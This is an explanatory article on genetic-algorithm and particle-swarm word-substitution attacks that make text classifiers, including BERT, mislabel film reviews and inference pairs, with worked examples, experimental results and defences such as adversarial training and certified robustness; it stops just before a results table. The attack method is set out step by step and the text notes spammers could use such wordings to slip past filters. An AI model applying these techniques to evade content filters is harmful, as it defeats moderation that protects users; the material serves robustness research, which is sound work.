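# Genetic-algorithm and particle-swarm word substitution attacks on text classifiers

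## Word substitution as a search problem

A word substitution attack makes a text classifier give a wrong label by replacing some of the words in a text with near-synonyms. Genetic-algorithm and particle-swarm attacks both keep a group of altered copies of the text, submit them to the classifier, and use its outputs to guide further substitutions towards a wrong label. Researchers run these attacks mainly to test how much a classifier depends on particular words, and sometimes to produce extra training data that makes it harder to fool. Filters for spam and abusive comments are also text classifiers, and spammers want wordings that get past them.

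A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and output the most probable one. The classifier under attack is called the victim model.

### The two tasks

Sentiment analysis classifies a text as expressing a positive or a negative opinion, and attack researchers test it almost entirely on film reviews. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB after the website the reviews come from, holds 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews for training a classifier and another 25,000 for testing. The reviews are long, averaging well over 200 words.

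The other two film collections consist of single sentences. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, built the MR set from 10,662 Rotten Tomatoes snippets and gave each snippet the label of the review it came from, so a lukewarm sentence from a positive review counts as positive. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, took the same snippets and had people rate them, phrase by phrase, on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 drops the sentences rated neutral, about a fifth of the total, and keeps 6,920 for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for testing. Since MR and SST-2 share their raw material, they are not really independent tests of an attack.

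In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the standard dataset for this task. Workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

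SNLI has 570,152 pairs. The early genetic and swarm attacks change only the hypothesis, which averages 8 words, compared with 14 for the premise. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and all five labels matched in only 58% of them. Some of the disagreement over the labels of altered sentences would therefore exist without any attack.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

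An adversarial text is an altered version of a text that the victim model had labelled correctly. The model mislabels the altered version, although a person would still give it the original label. Changing a single word can be enough to cause the error. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of the same name, gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" was replaced with "spotless", the classifier rated the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

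*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the first genetic attack, gives an example from natural language inference. The premise has a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line". The victim model classified the pair as entailment with 86% confidence. When the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, the prediction became contradiction with 43% confidence, which can be the highest figure among three labels. Contradiction was the target label, the wrong label that the attacker had picked beforehand. Other attacks accept any wrong label. The two kinds of attack are equivalent on a two-label task, but on the three-label SNLI dataset an attack that accepts either wrong label is easier, so their success rates are not comparable.

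How an attacker searches for such swaps depends on what the victim model returns. Alzantot and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design, parameters or training data, and who can only submit texts and read the resulting label and probabilities. This is called score access, and each text submitted, with the output received, is a query. Under hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted label. A web service that returns "positive, 99%" grants score access, whereas a spam filter that moves a message to another folder reveals only a label. An attacker with score access can tell that a swap helped if it raises the target label's probability from 10% to 25%, but an attacker who sees only labels can't detect any progress until the predicted label changes.

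### Why gradients do not hand over a word

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the damaging direction. This works because pixel values can change by small amounts. Words are discrete, with no intermediate steps between "perfect" and "spotless", so the output has no derivative with respect to a word.

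A neural classifier first turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), so an attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to that vector. But a small step along the gradient generally lands on a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker then has to move to a nearby real word, and the gradient predicts the effect of that move only roughly. Alzantot and colleagues also object that replacing every word with a neighbour produces sentences that read as odd or ungrammatical, whereas changing every pixel slightly leaves an image looking the same.

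Zang, Qi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* that computing a gradient also requires full knowledge of the victim model. Score access does not provide this. An attacker who has the model's internals can make some use of gradients but still needs a search. For example, the library by Morris and colleagues includes an attack that uses gradients to propose swaps and then searches among the proposals.

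### The size of the search space

For each position in the text, the attacker draws up a substitute set of the replacement words allowed there. The search space is every text that can be built from these sets and satisfies the attack's constraints. A constraint might require a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, or the whole altered sentence to stay above a threshold on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) treats each constraint as a yes-or-no test C_j and defines the search space S(x) of an original text x as the set of altered texts x′ for which every C_j(x, x′) is true.

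Leave the constraints aside for a moment and the counting is simple. If the text has W words and each has T substitutes, every position offers T + 1 choices, since the original word may also stay. The choices multiply, and one of the combinations is the unaltered text, so the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

A sentence of 10 words with 4 substitutes each has 5^10 − 1 = 9,765,624 altered versions. A 100-word review, the maximum length Alzantot and colleagues allowed for IMDB texts, has 5^100 − 1, or about 7.9 × 10^69, with the same number of substitutes per word. At a million queries a second, an attacker could test every version of the sentence in about ten seconds, but would need roughly 10^56 years for the review.

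Constraints can greatly reduce these numbers. If the attack may change at most a quarter of the words, the ten-word sentence allows one or two swaps. That makes 40 texts with one change and 720 with two, and an attacker could try all 760. The need for a clever search comes mostly from length, since the 100-word review still has about 6 × 10^32 versions even with at most 20 words changed.

Larger substitute sets also enlarge the search space. Four substitutes per word is realistic for some methods of finding synonyms; Zang and colleagues counted between three and four on average for two of them. Their own method, which draws on a dictionary of basic units of meaning, supplied between 11 and 14. With 14 substitutes at each of 100 positions, the number of candidate texts rises to about 4 × 10^117. Yoo and colleagues point out that a larger search space amounts to a looser definition of an acceptable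 change and contains more texts that fool the victim model, so the success rate rises even if the search itself has not improved. This bears on most published comparisons. When a paper introduces a new search together with new substitute sets, the overall success rate does not show which of them caused the improvement.

### Searching with a population

A genetic algorithm begins with a population of a few dozen copies of the original text, each with one word replaced. It submits every copy to the victim model and records the copy's fitness, which under score access is usually the probability of the target label. To build the next generation, selection draws pairs of parents at random, favoring fitter copies. Crossover makes a child from each pair by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other, and mutation then changes one word of the child. This repeats until the victim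 model assigns the target label to a copy, or the attack fails by reaching a set number of generations. Alzantot and colleagues used 60 copies and at most 20 generations. Zang and colleagues used the same limits for their particle swarm, which moves the copies towards the best wordings found so far instead of recombining them.

Crossover can combine word substitutions from two parent sentences, but it can also undo some of them. For example, if the original sentence is "The film had terrible acting and a dull plot", one parent might be "The movie had terrible acting and a boring plot" and the other "The film had horrible acting and a dull story". One possible child is "The movie had horrible acting and a dull plot", which keeps "movie" from the first parent and "horrible" from the second but changes "boring" back to "dull" and "story" back to "plot".

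A population of candidate texts may get past dead ends that stop a search holding only one. Imagine a negative review to which the victim model gives a 22% probability of being positive. Swap A alone lowers this to 20% and swap B alone to 21%, but together they raise it to 58%. A third swap, C, raises it to 30%, after which no further single change helps. A search that holds one text and accepts only improvements will take C and stop. In a population, the copies carrying A and B can still become parents, though they are less likely to. Selection in proportion to fitness draws the 20% copy two-thirds as often as the 30% one. If the A and B copies are paired as parents, and each position comes from either parent with equal chance, then on average one child in four inherits both swaps and is classified as positive.

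There is little evidence on whether victim models create many such dead ends, and the two experiments described here did not count them directly. Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic attack on IMDB with a baseline that applied the same mutation step greedily, without a population. The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and the baseline on 52%, and the genetic attack changed fewer words. But the baseline was weak because the mutation step picks the word to replace at random. Yoo and colleagues compared the genetic search with more systematic methods in identical search spaces, and it often did no better than a greedy search that tries every position and keeps the best change. Beam search, which keeps a few of the best texts at each step and never crosses them, did better still. With eight texts, it matched or beat the genetic search on success rate in 14 of 15 comparisons.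 Much of any benefit from a population may therefore come from keeping several candidates, with crossover adding little.

### Four measures

The success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack produces the intended wrong label within its limits. Experimenters normally attack only texts that the victim model already labels correctly, because otherwise the model's ordinary errors would count as successes.

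The modification rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. Comparing it across datasets requires care, because one changed word is 1% of a 100-word review but 12.5% of an eight-word hypothesis. Under a 25% cap, an attacker can change at most two words of that hypothesis. Alzantot and colleagues attribute their attack's lower success on SNLI to the dataset's short sentences.

Validity is the share of successful altered texts that people still give the original label. Zang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes "she" to "he" in a text given to a classifier that guesses a person's gender. The classifier's answer changes, but the new answer is right, so the altered text is not valid. A search cannot check validity because it has only the victim model's output and the automatic constraints, so experimenters have to pay people to read small samples of the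 texts. A success rate means little without the validity figure, since an attack that succeeds on 90% of texts with a validity of 70% produces a real adversarial text for only 63% of the texts attacked.

The query count is the number of times an attack queries the classifier for one text, and it is a proxy for both running time and the risk of detection. Yoo and colleagues report the average per successfully attacked text, which differs from an average that includes failed attacks. Population searches have high query counts because every generation requires new queries for dozens of copies of the text.

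TextAttack, an open-source Python library that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, splits an attack into four parts that users can recombine: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating substitutes and a search method. Its developers rebuilt 16 published attacks in this form, including the genetic attack of 2018, two revisions of it from 2019 and the particle swarm attack. An experimenter can therefore change the search method while keeping the search space the same.

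## The genetic attack of 2018

Alzantot and colleagues built their attack from two parts. A routine called Perturb changes one word of a text, and a loop around it keeps a population of texts, breeds new ones and passes each new text to Perturb. Perturb contains all the rules about synonyms and grammar, while the loop uses only the victim model's probabilities.

### How Perturb changes one word

Perturb replaces one word in a text that may already contain swaps. It picks the word at random, with probability proportional to the word's number of neighbours, which are other words whose vectors lie within a distance of 0.5. It never picks words with no neighbours or common articles and prepositions such as "a" and "to".

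This weighting keeps the attack from wasting steps on words it can't replace, but it doesn't depend on the victim model. If "dreadful" and "cinema" have the same number of neighbours, Perturb draws them equally often, although only "dreadful" is likely to matter much to a sentiment classifier.

Perturb then looks up the eight nearest neighbours of the chosen word and drops any further away than 0.5. The limit of eight restricts the number of candidates for words with many near-synonyms. If a word has few, its eighth-nearest neighbour may have little to do with it, and the distance limit can remove such neighbours.

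The next filter is a language model, which estimates how well a word fits its context. Alzantot and colleagues used one trained on Google's billion-word text collection and kept the four candidates with the highest scores. They set no minimum score, so four candidates survive even if all eight read badly, and a word with only three neighbours keeps all three. In an earlier version of the paper, they kept the three candidates whose scores were closest to the original word's score, which could exclude a word because it fit the context much better than the original.

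The final step is the only one that queries the victim model. Perturb submits the text with each remaining candidate in place and inserts the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

One published example is a review containing the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack changed the first two instances of "terrible" to "horrific" and the third to "horrifying", because Perturb treats each position separately. It also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". These changes moved the victim model's prediction from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence. The altered review includes the phrase "I regarded slightly funny", so the language model doesn't filter out every grammatical error.

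The paper does not specify what happens when all four candidates lower the target label's probability. Under a literal reading, Perturb inserts the one that lowers it least. In that case, OpenAttack, another open-source attack library, leaves the text unchanged, while TextAttack tries other words until one raises the probability. Both libraries therefore reject any mutation that lowers the fitness, which weakens the argument that a population can get past dead ends by combining swaps that each lower it.

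The published description also allows Perturb to replace the same word twice. The second replacement is chosen from the neighbours of the first, so two steps of up to 0.5 can lead as far as 1.0 from the original word. Both libraries prevent this by skipping changed positions while unchanged ones remain. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) revise the attack because of a related problem. The language model scores each candidate within the already altered text, so one swap can affect whether another is allowed, which makes the search space hard to define.

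### Counter-fitted embeddings

The quality of the substitutes depends mostly on the word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues started from GloVe, a widely used set of vectors based on how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and this includes antonyms. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that used this list could reverse the meaning of a sentence and still count as a success.

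Counter-fitting corrects finished vectors with the help of dictionaries. It measures the distance d between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it moves the vectors to minimise the sum of three costs:

- For each pair of antonyms the cost is max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms the cost is d itself, which pulls the two vectors together.
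- For each pair of words that were close in the original space, the cost is max(0, d_new − d_old), which discourages the procedure from separating them.

The third term in the loss function preserves what the vectors had already captured about words that the dictionaries don't cover. There are many such words, since Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words.

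After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a test that compares the vectors with people's rankings of word pairs by similarity, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Individual annotators average 0.78, so the vectors still contain many errors that people don't make. Errors like "afford" show why the attack also needs a language model, which should rank "an afford film" very low. A language model helps less with words that fit the same contexts but mean different things. When Mrkšić and colleagues counter-fitted another set of vectors, the procedure corrected the pair "sunset" and "sunrise" but left "groom" and "bride" far too similar, along with "dinner" and "breakfast".

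Alzantot and colleagues used Euclidean distance and saw no noticeable improvement when they tried the cosine instead. If all vectors have length 1, their limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, and vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so an antonym pair that counter-fitting has fully separated is well outside the limit. The attacker's vectors are independent of those inside the victim model, so using them requires no knowledge of the model.

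### From one generation to the next

The loop begins by calling Perturb 60 times on the original text, which gives 60 copies with one changed word each. Many of these copies may be identical, because Perturb always chooses the same replacement for a given position, the best of four candidates. The first population therefore can't contain more distinct texts than the original has replaceable words.

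The attack then runs the victim model on each copy and uses the probability of the target label as the copy's fitness. If the model assigns the target label to the fittest copy, the attack returns that copy and stops.

Otherwise that copy passes unchanged into the next generation. Crossover and mutation can both make a good text worse, but keeping the best one guarantees that the population's highest fitness never falls.

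The other 59 places go to children. For each child, the attack draws two parents independently, and copy i has the probability

p_i = F_i / (F_1 + F_2 + … + F_60),

where F_i is its fitness. This is fitness-proportionate selection, which gives even weak copies some chance of passing on their swaps.

Since the rule depends on ratios, it distinguishes sharply between copies when the victim model is confident. If the target label has a probability of 0.001 in one copy and 0.004 in another, the second becomes a parent four times as often. Near the decision boundary, a copy at 0.44 is drawn only 1.1 times as often as one at 0.40. In TextAttack, the chance of selection instead grows with exp(fitness/0.3). The copies at 0.001 and 0.004 then have almost exactly the same chance, so TextAttack selects nearly at random in the early generations against a confident model.

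The crossover is uniform, so each word of the child is equally likely to come from either parent. This is easy with word substitutions because every copy has the same number of words in the same order, so the twelfth word of one parent always corresponds to the twelfth word of the other. The crossover does not check the grammar of the result, and two replacements that each fitted their own sentence may clash in the child. Yoo and colleagues therefore added a constraint check to their version, which retries a failed crossover up to 20 times and then uses one of the parents instead.

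Perturb then changes one word of the child. Without this step, the population could only reshuffle the swaps that it already contained.

The fitness score does not depend on how many words have changed. On average, a child inherits half of its parents' combined changes, and Perturb adds one more, so two parents with five changes each produce children with about six. The average grows by roughly one word per generation, so a 100-word review reaches a limit of 20 changed words at about the same time as the attack reaches its limit of 20 generations. The number of changes stays down mainly because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

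### One generation, worked through

The following example is invented, including the probabilities. A sentiment classifier correctly labels this 16-word review negative: "A dull plot, stale jokes and a rushed ending left the whole audience checking their phones". The attacker wants the label "positive" and may change at most 20% of the words, which allows three changes. The population has four copies instead of 60 to keep the arithmetic short.

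| Copy | Changed word | Fitness | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dull → boring | 0.22 | 22% |
| B | jokes → gags | 0.30 | 30% |
| C | rushed → hurried | 0.35 | 35% |
| D | plot → storyline | 0.13 | 13% |

No copy has reached 0.5, so the classifier still rates all four as negative. Copy C, the fittest, passes unchanged into the next generation. The attack fills the other three places with children and draws two parents for each. The four fitness values happen to add up to 1, so they are also the selection probabilities. Over six draws, copy C is drawn about twice on average, and there is a 43% chance that copy D is never drawn. If it isn't, "storyline" disappears from the population unless a mutation brings it back.

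Suppose the first pair is C and B. They differ at only two positions, so crossover has four equally likely outcomes: the child gets both "gags" and "hurried", only "gags", only "hurried", or neither. Say it gets both, and its fitness at this point would be 0.44.

Perturb then draws the word "dull". The language model has left "boring", "tedious", "dreary" and "bland" as candidates, and the classifier gives the four resulting texts probabilities of 0.47, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.41 of being positive. Perturb inserts "tedious", which gives the highest probability, and the child now begins "A tedious plot, stale gags and a hurried ending".

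The second pair is C and A. Crossover takes "rushed" from A and "dull" from C, which restores the original review. Perturb then changes "stale" to "musty", giving the child a fitness of 0.27. For the third child, the attack draws B twice. Crossing a text with itself changes nothing, so the child is B with one more swap, "audience" to "viewers", and has a fitness of 0.33. With only four copies, 28% of pairs contain the same copy twice. In a population of 60 with similar fitness values, about one pair in 60 does.

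| Copy in the next generation | Changed words | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| C, unchanged | hurried | 0.35 |
| Child of C and B | tedious, gags, hurried | 0.52 |
| Child of C and A | musty | 0.27 |
| Child of B and B | gags, viewers | 0.33 |

The attack stops after evaluating this generation because the classifier rates one of the copies as positive. That copy has three of its 16 words changed, or 18.75%, just inside the limit. Crossover combined two useful swaps in one child and dropped two from another, and the mutation added the last eight percentage points.

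### The experiments on IMDB and SNLI

Alzantot and colleagues attacked one classifier for each task. The IMDB classifier was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward, and it labelled 90% of the test reviews correctly. The SNLI classifier was a simpler feed-forward network with 83% accuracy. It added up the word vectors of each sentence and passed the two sums through three layers, so word order did not affect its answer.

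The test texts were 1,000 IMDB reviews and 500 SNLI pairs, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly. On IMDB, the attack tried to change positive labels to negative and negative labels to positive. On SNLI, it could edit only the hypothesis and had to change entailment to contradiction or contradiction to entailment. An attack counted as a failure if it ran out of generations or changed more than 20% of the words on IMDB, or 25% on SNLI.

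| | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Texts attacked | 1,000 | 500 |
| Success rate, genetic attack | 97% | 70% |
| Mean modification rate, genetic attack | 14.7% | 23% |
| Success rate, greedy Perturb baseline | 52% | not reported |
| Mean modification rate, greedy Perturb baseline | 19% | not reported |
| Average time per success | 43.5 seconds | 5 seconds |

The times were measured on a single graphics card of the period. TextAttack warns that the attack's language model is very slow and recommends a faster version, so the victim model probably accounts for only part of these times.

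In the earlier version of the paper, Alzantot and colleagues attacked 100 reviews with up to 50 generations, and every attack succeeded. The share of changed words varied widely, with an average of 8.7% but a median of only 4.2%, and for 20 reviews a single swap was enough. Some of these must already have been close to the decision boundary. The victim model had rated one review negative with a confidence of just 50.53%, and changing "trite" to "petty" made it positive. But another review went from 100% positive to 57.89% negative after three swaps, one of which turned "well directed" into "alright directed".

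Larger classifiers were also vulnerable. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) tested BERT, a much bigger network that Google had pretrained on general text, after fine-tuning it on IMDB. Its accuracy under a genetic attack was 16.4%.

### Why short hypotheses are harder

The hypotheses in the experiment averaged 9 words, whereas the IMDB reviews averaged 229 words before Alzantot and colleagues cut them to 100. The limits on changes therefore allow two swaps in a typical hypothesis and 20 in a 100-word review. The attack can combine many small effects in a review, but it has to change the prediction for a typical hypothesis with at most two swaps.

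The genetic algorithm also has only a few generations in which to work. Copies in the first population have one changed word, those in the second have about two, and those in the third have about three, which exceeds the limit for a nine-word text. After that, only children that lost some of their parents' swaps in crossover can succeed. The mean modification rate of 23% suggests that most successful attacks changed as many words as the limit allowed, since two words out of nine is 22%.

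The number of permitted texts is small too. For example, the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line" has five words without its articles and prepositions. If each has four substitutes, there are 20 texts with one change and 160 with two. An attacker could try all 180, while the first population of 60 copies contains at most five different texts. When the attack fails on a sentence like this, the most likely reason is that no permitted text produces the target label, in which case a better search would not help.

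The experiments of Yoo and colleagues support this reading. They ran ten search methods against a BERT classifier on SNLI, all in the same search space based on counter-fitted embeddings. The choice of method made little difference in this setting. Success rates ranged from 18.3% to 20.1%, even though one of the methods replaced words in random order.

The greedy baseline's failure on SNLI is harder to explain. Alzantot and colleagues left it out of their results because, they write, it never succeeded within the limit on changes. Yet the "runner" sentence needed only one change, from "runner" to "racer". A random draw among five words with equally many neighbours would pick "runner" about one time in five, and a second permitted swap would give it another chance. Even a poor search should succeed on some sentences of this kind, and the paper doesn't explain why this one never did.

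### What the greedy baseline proves

Alzantot and colleagues take the gap between the baseline's 52% success rate on IMDB and the genetic attack's 97% as evidence for population-based optimisation. Both attacks were tested with the same synonyms, language model and victim model, so the substitutes can't be the reason for the gap. But the baseline, which applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text, differs from the genetic attack in other ways besides having no population.

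One difference is that the genetic attack searches more. On a 100-word review, it can call Perturb nearly 1,200 times, while the baseline can call it about 20 times before reaching the limit on changes. A fairer comparison would restart the baseline from the original review after each failure, since it draws its words at random and may succeed on a later run. If every run had a 52% chance of success on every review, at least one of five runs would succeed on 97% of reviews. The true figure would be lower because real reviews differ in difficulty, but repetition alone could still close much of the gap.

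The limit on changes also hurts the baseline more than the genetic attack. The baseline keeps every swap it makes, including those on words that barely affect the classifier. Its mean modification rate was 19%, just under the permitted 20%, so it probably failed on many reviews because it reached the limit. The genetic attack can drop swaps that have little effect during crossover, or discard the copies that contain them. This is an advantage of using a population, though a search that chose its words more carefully would make fewer useless swaps.

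Yoo and colleagues compared genetic search with methods that modify a single text. One of these goes through the words in random order and makes the best swap at each, much like the 2018 baseline. The genetic search had a higher success rate in all 15 comparisons with it, by between 2 and 31 percentage points. Against a greedy search that tries every position before each swap, the genetic search was ahead in ten comparisons, never by more than about 6 points. It was behind in the other five, all on Yelp reviews, which were the longest texts in the study and the most similar to IMDB reviews. A search that modified a single text but chose better which words to replace would therefore probably have achieved most of the 2018 genetic attack's gain over its baseline on long reviews.

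Neither study measures the effect of crossover separately. Doing so would require running the same loop with and without crossover, for example by giving each child only one parent, and comparing success rates at an equal number of queries. Alzantot and colleagues did not report such a test, so their results show that the whole attack works well, but not how much each part contributes.

### The study with 20 readers

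Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the altered reviews as positive or negative, to check whether the reviews had kept their sentiment. The volunteers' answers matched the original labels in 92.3% of cases. If 92.3% of all the successful texts kept their sentiment, the attack produced a valid adversarial text for about 90% of the reviews it attacked.

That is only a rough estimate, because the 92.3% is a share of responses, not of texts. The mismatches could come from a few reviews whose sentiment had clearly changed or from occasional disagreement over many. There are also no volunteer labels for the unaltered reviews. People sometimes misjudge an ordinary review, particularly one cut off after 100 words, so some of the 7.7% may not be due to the attack.

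In a second task, the volunteers rated how similar each original was to its altered version, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, with a reported margin of 0.25. Alzantot and colleagues conclude that the perceived difference is small, which seems generous given that the middle of the scale is 2.5. In the earlier version of the paper, six volunteers gave an average rating of 1.7 and matched the original label 94.3% of the time. So readers could usually still tell whether a review was positive, but they noticed the changes.

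The volunteers saw no SNLI texts, so the 92.3% from the film reviews doesn't show how often the attack changes the correct label on SNLI, where a small shift in meaning can be enough. In one published example, the premise describes a girl in yellow shorts fishing at a pond, and the hypothesis has a girl in a dress looking off a cliff. The attack changed "dress" to "skirt" and "cliff" to "ravine", and the model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. This text is valid because a girl in shorts isn't wearing a skirt either, so the correct label is still contradiction. In another example, protesters are walking down a street with signs, and the attack changed "signs of protest" to "signals of protest" in the hypothesis. The model switched from entailment to contradiction. Contradiction is clearly wrong, but some readers might doubt that the premise still entails the new sentence.

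### The attempt at adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial reviews from the IMDB training set, added them to the original 25,000 and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly 100% of the added reviews correctly, but on the test set it was no more robust to the attack than the old one. The researchers attribute this to the diversity of the altered texts and the difficulty of defending against such attacks.

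A simpler explanation lies in the set-up. The added reviews made up less than 4% of the new training set, and each showed only one of many possible combinations of swaps. Jia and colleagues calculate that the median IMDB review has 10^31 permitted variants under their version of the substitution rules. The new model may have needed only to memorise the added reviews to get them right. The attack had also found its 1,000 texts by exploiting the old model's weaknesses. A model trained from scratch has somewhat different weaknesses, and the attack searches for those afresh.

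Later experiments had more success with larger numbers of altered texts. With a different form of data augmentation, Jia and colleagues raised the accuracy of IMDB classifiers on adversarially altered reviews from 8% to 35%. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) used a set of news articles to compare making one altered version of every training text in advance with attacking the current model throughout training. The second method gave better protection against all four attacks tested, which fits the idea that altered texts go out of date as the model changes.

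Training against one search method can also protect a model against another. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) trained models on new texts that a different attack kept generating during training, then tested them against a reimplementation of the 2018 genetic attack limited to 2,000 queries. These models kept the highest accuracy of all those compared.

Generating new altered texts throughout training may not always be necessary, however. *SemRoDe* (2024) generated its altered texts only once, during the first pass through the training data, and trained the classifier to represent original and altered texts in similar ways. In a test with BERT on the MR film snippets, this was enough for robustness to word-level attacks. The 2018 failure therefore shows little about adversarial training in general, only that a model can learn 1,000 altered reviews almost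 perfectly and remain just as easy to fool with new ones.

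## Two revisions of 2019 built to test defenses

Most researchers who train a classifier to resist word substitutions test it by attacking it and counting the texts it still labels correctly. In 2019, two groups modified the genetic attack for this purpose. Jia and colleagues tightened its rules enough to state exactly which texts an attacker may use. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, loosened the rules to make the search stronger.

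### Substitute sets fixed in advance

In the 2018 attack, one swap can affect which others are allowed. Jia and colleagues instead use the original text to choose the substitutes for every position before the search begins. They start with the same kind of neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings as Alzantot and colleagues, at most eight per word, and then use a language model to filter out those that don't fit.

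For the word x_i at position i, a candidate c stays in the substitute set if

log P(6 words before, c, 6 words after) ≥ log P(6 words before, x_i, 6 words after) − 5,

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the passage. If the logarithms are natural, the altered passage may be up to 148 times less probable than the original, so the check removes only candidates that fit much worse. The language model of 2018 was slower, and Alzantot and colleagues could show it only one word on either side of the candidate. Unlike the 2018 ranking, a threshold can pass all eight candidates or none.

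The formula always uses the original surrounding words, so the set of allowed words at one position doesn't depend on substitutions at other positions. The attacker may change every word that has a substitute, choosing any member of its set. The search space is therefore every combination of these choices, which comes to 10^271 texts for one IMDB review.

The drawback is that the language model checks each substitute separately in the original sentence, so substitutes that pass individually may still clash when combined. In one published example, the attack changed the classifier's prediction for a glowing review of a Jim Carrey film from positive to negative by replacing 16 of its 60 words, or 27%, more than the 20% that Alzantot and colleagues allowed. "Incredible" became "unthinkable", "till" became "unless", and "so many times" became "too many time". Jia and colleagues cite the 2018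 study with volunteers as evidence that the substitutions preserve the label, but those volunteers read only texts within the 20% limit.

### Drift over repeated swaps

The fixed sets also stop a word's meaning from drifting over repeated swaps. With the 2018 limit of 0.5 per step, three swaps at one position can move a word a distance of 1.5, more than the 1.41 between fully separated antonyms.

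Jia and colleagues considered a simple defense in which the classifier treats all neighbouring words as the same word. Any two words linked by a chain of neighbours then fall into one group. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

An attack that follows these chains is likely to drift towards the opposite meaning. If the original review is negative and the word "bad" moves a few steps towards "good", the probability of a positive label should rise, and the search will keep the change. The victim model may then be right to label the text positive, but the attack still counts as a success.

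Comparing every substitute with the original word stops this, because it keeps each word in the final text within one step of the original. Jia and colleagues also forbid a second swap at the same position, though the fixed sets would be enough to prevent drift, since a second swap could only pick another neighbour of the same original word. The fixed sets can't prevent a bad first swap. "Till" and "unless" are one step apart in the embeddings, and so are "did" and "am", which the attack also exchanged in the Jim Carrey review.

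### What a certificate covers

With a fixed search space, a classifier has a well-defined robust accuracy, the share of test texts that it labels correctly in every permitted version. A typical review has too many versions to compute this by trying them all. A genetic attack with 60 copies and 40 generations, the settings that Jia and colleagues used, evaluates 2,400 texts. Even if every mutation tries eight substitutes, the total is about 20,000, a tiny fraction of the review's versions. When the attack fails, the model may still mislabel a version that the attack never tried.

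Interval bound propagation calculates the range within which the model's output must lie, whichever substitutes the attacker chooses. In an invented example, a classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers up and answers "negative" if the sum is below zero. The three words of a short review score −1.2, −0.6 and 0.3. Each has four substitutes, and with them the first number can be anything from −1.2 to −0.7, the second from −0.9 to −0.2 and the third from 0.1 to 0.5. The highest possible sum is −0.7 − 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.4, so the classifier answers "negative" for all 125 versions of the review. Adding these three numbers proves it without checking each version.

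The principle is the same for a neural network, but there are more steps. Each word enters the network as a vector, and the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number in that vector across the substitute set. From those ranges it computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could produce, and it continues layer by layer to the output. If the whole final range lies on the side of the correct label, this is a proof, called a certificate, that the model labels every text in the search space correctly.

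However, the ranges can be too wide. Suppose a position allows two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both numbers range from 0 to 1, so the calculation also allows for (1, 1), which is neither word's vector. This error grows from layer to layer, and a model can fail to get a certificate for a text even when no permitted substitution would make it mislabel the text. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

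Ordinary models almost never get certificates, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to be certifiable. They minimised a weighted sum of the usual error and the worst error within the calculated range, starting with ranges of zero width and gradually widening them. The network also learns an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the ranges fit closely around each set of substitutes. Without this layer, the certified accuracy of their IMDB model never rose above 52.2%.

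### Accuracy under the genetic attack

Jia and colleagues attacked 1,000 random IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs, again changing only the hypothesis. They compared certified training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered versions of every training text. Each cell in the table lists the accuracy under the genetic attack, then the certified accuracy, both in percent.

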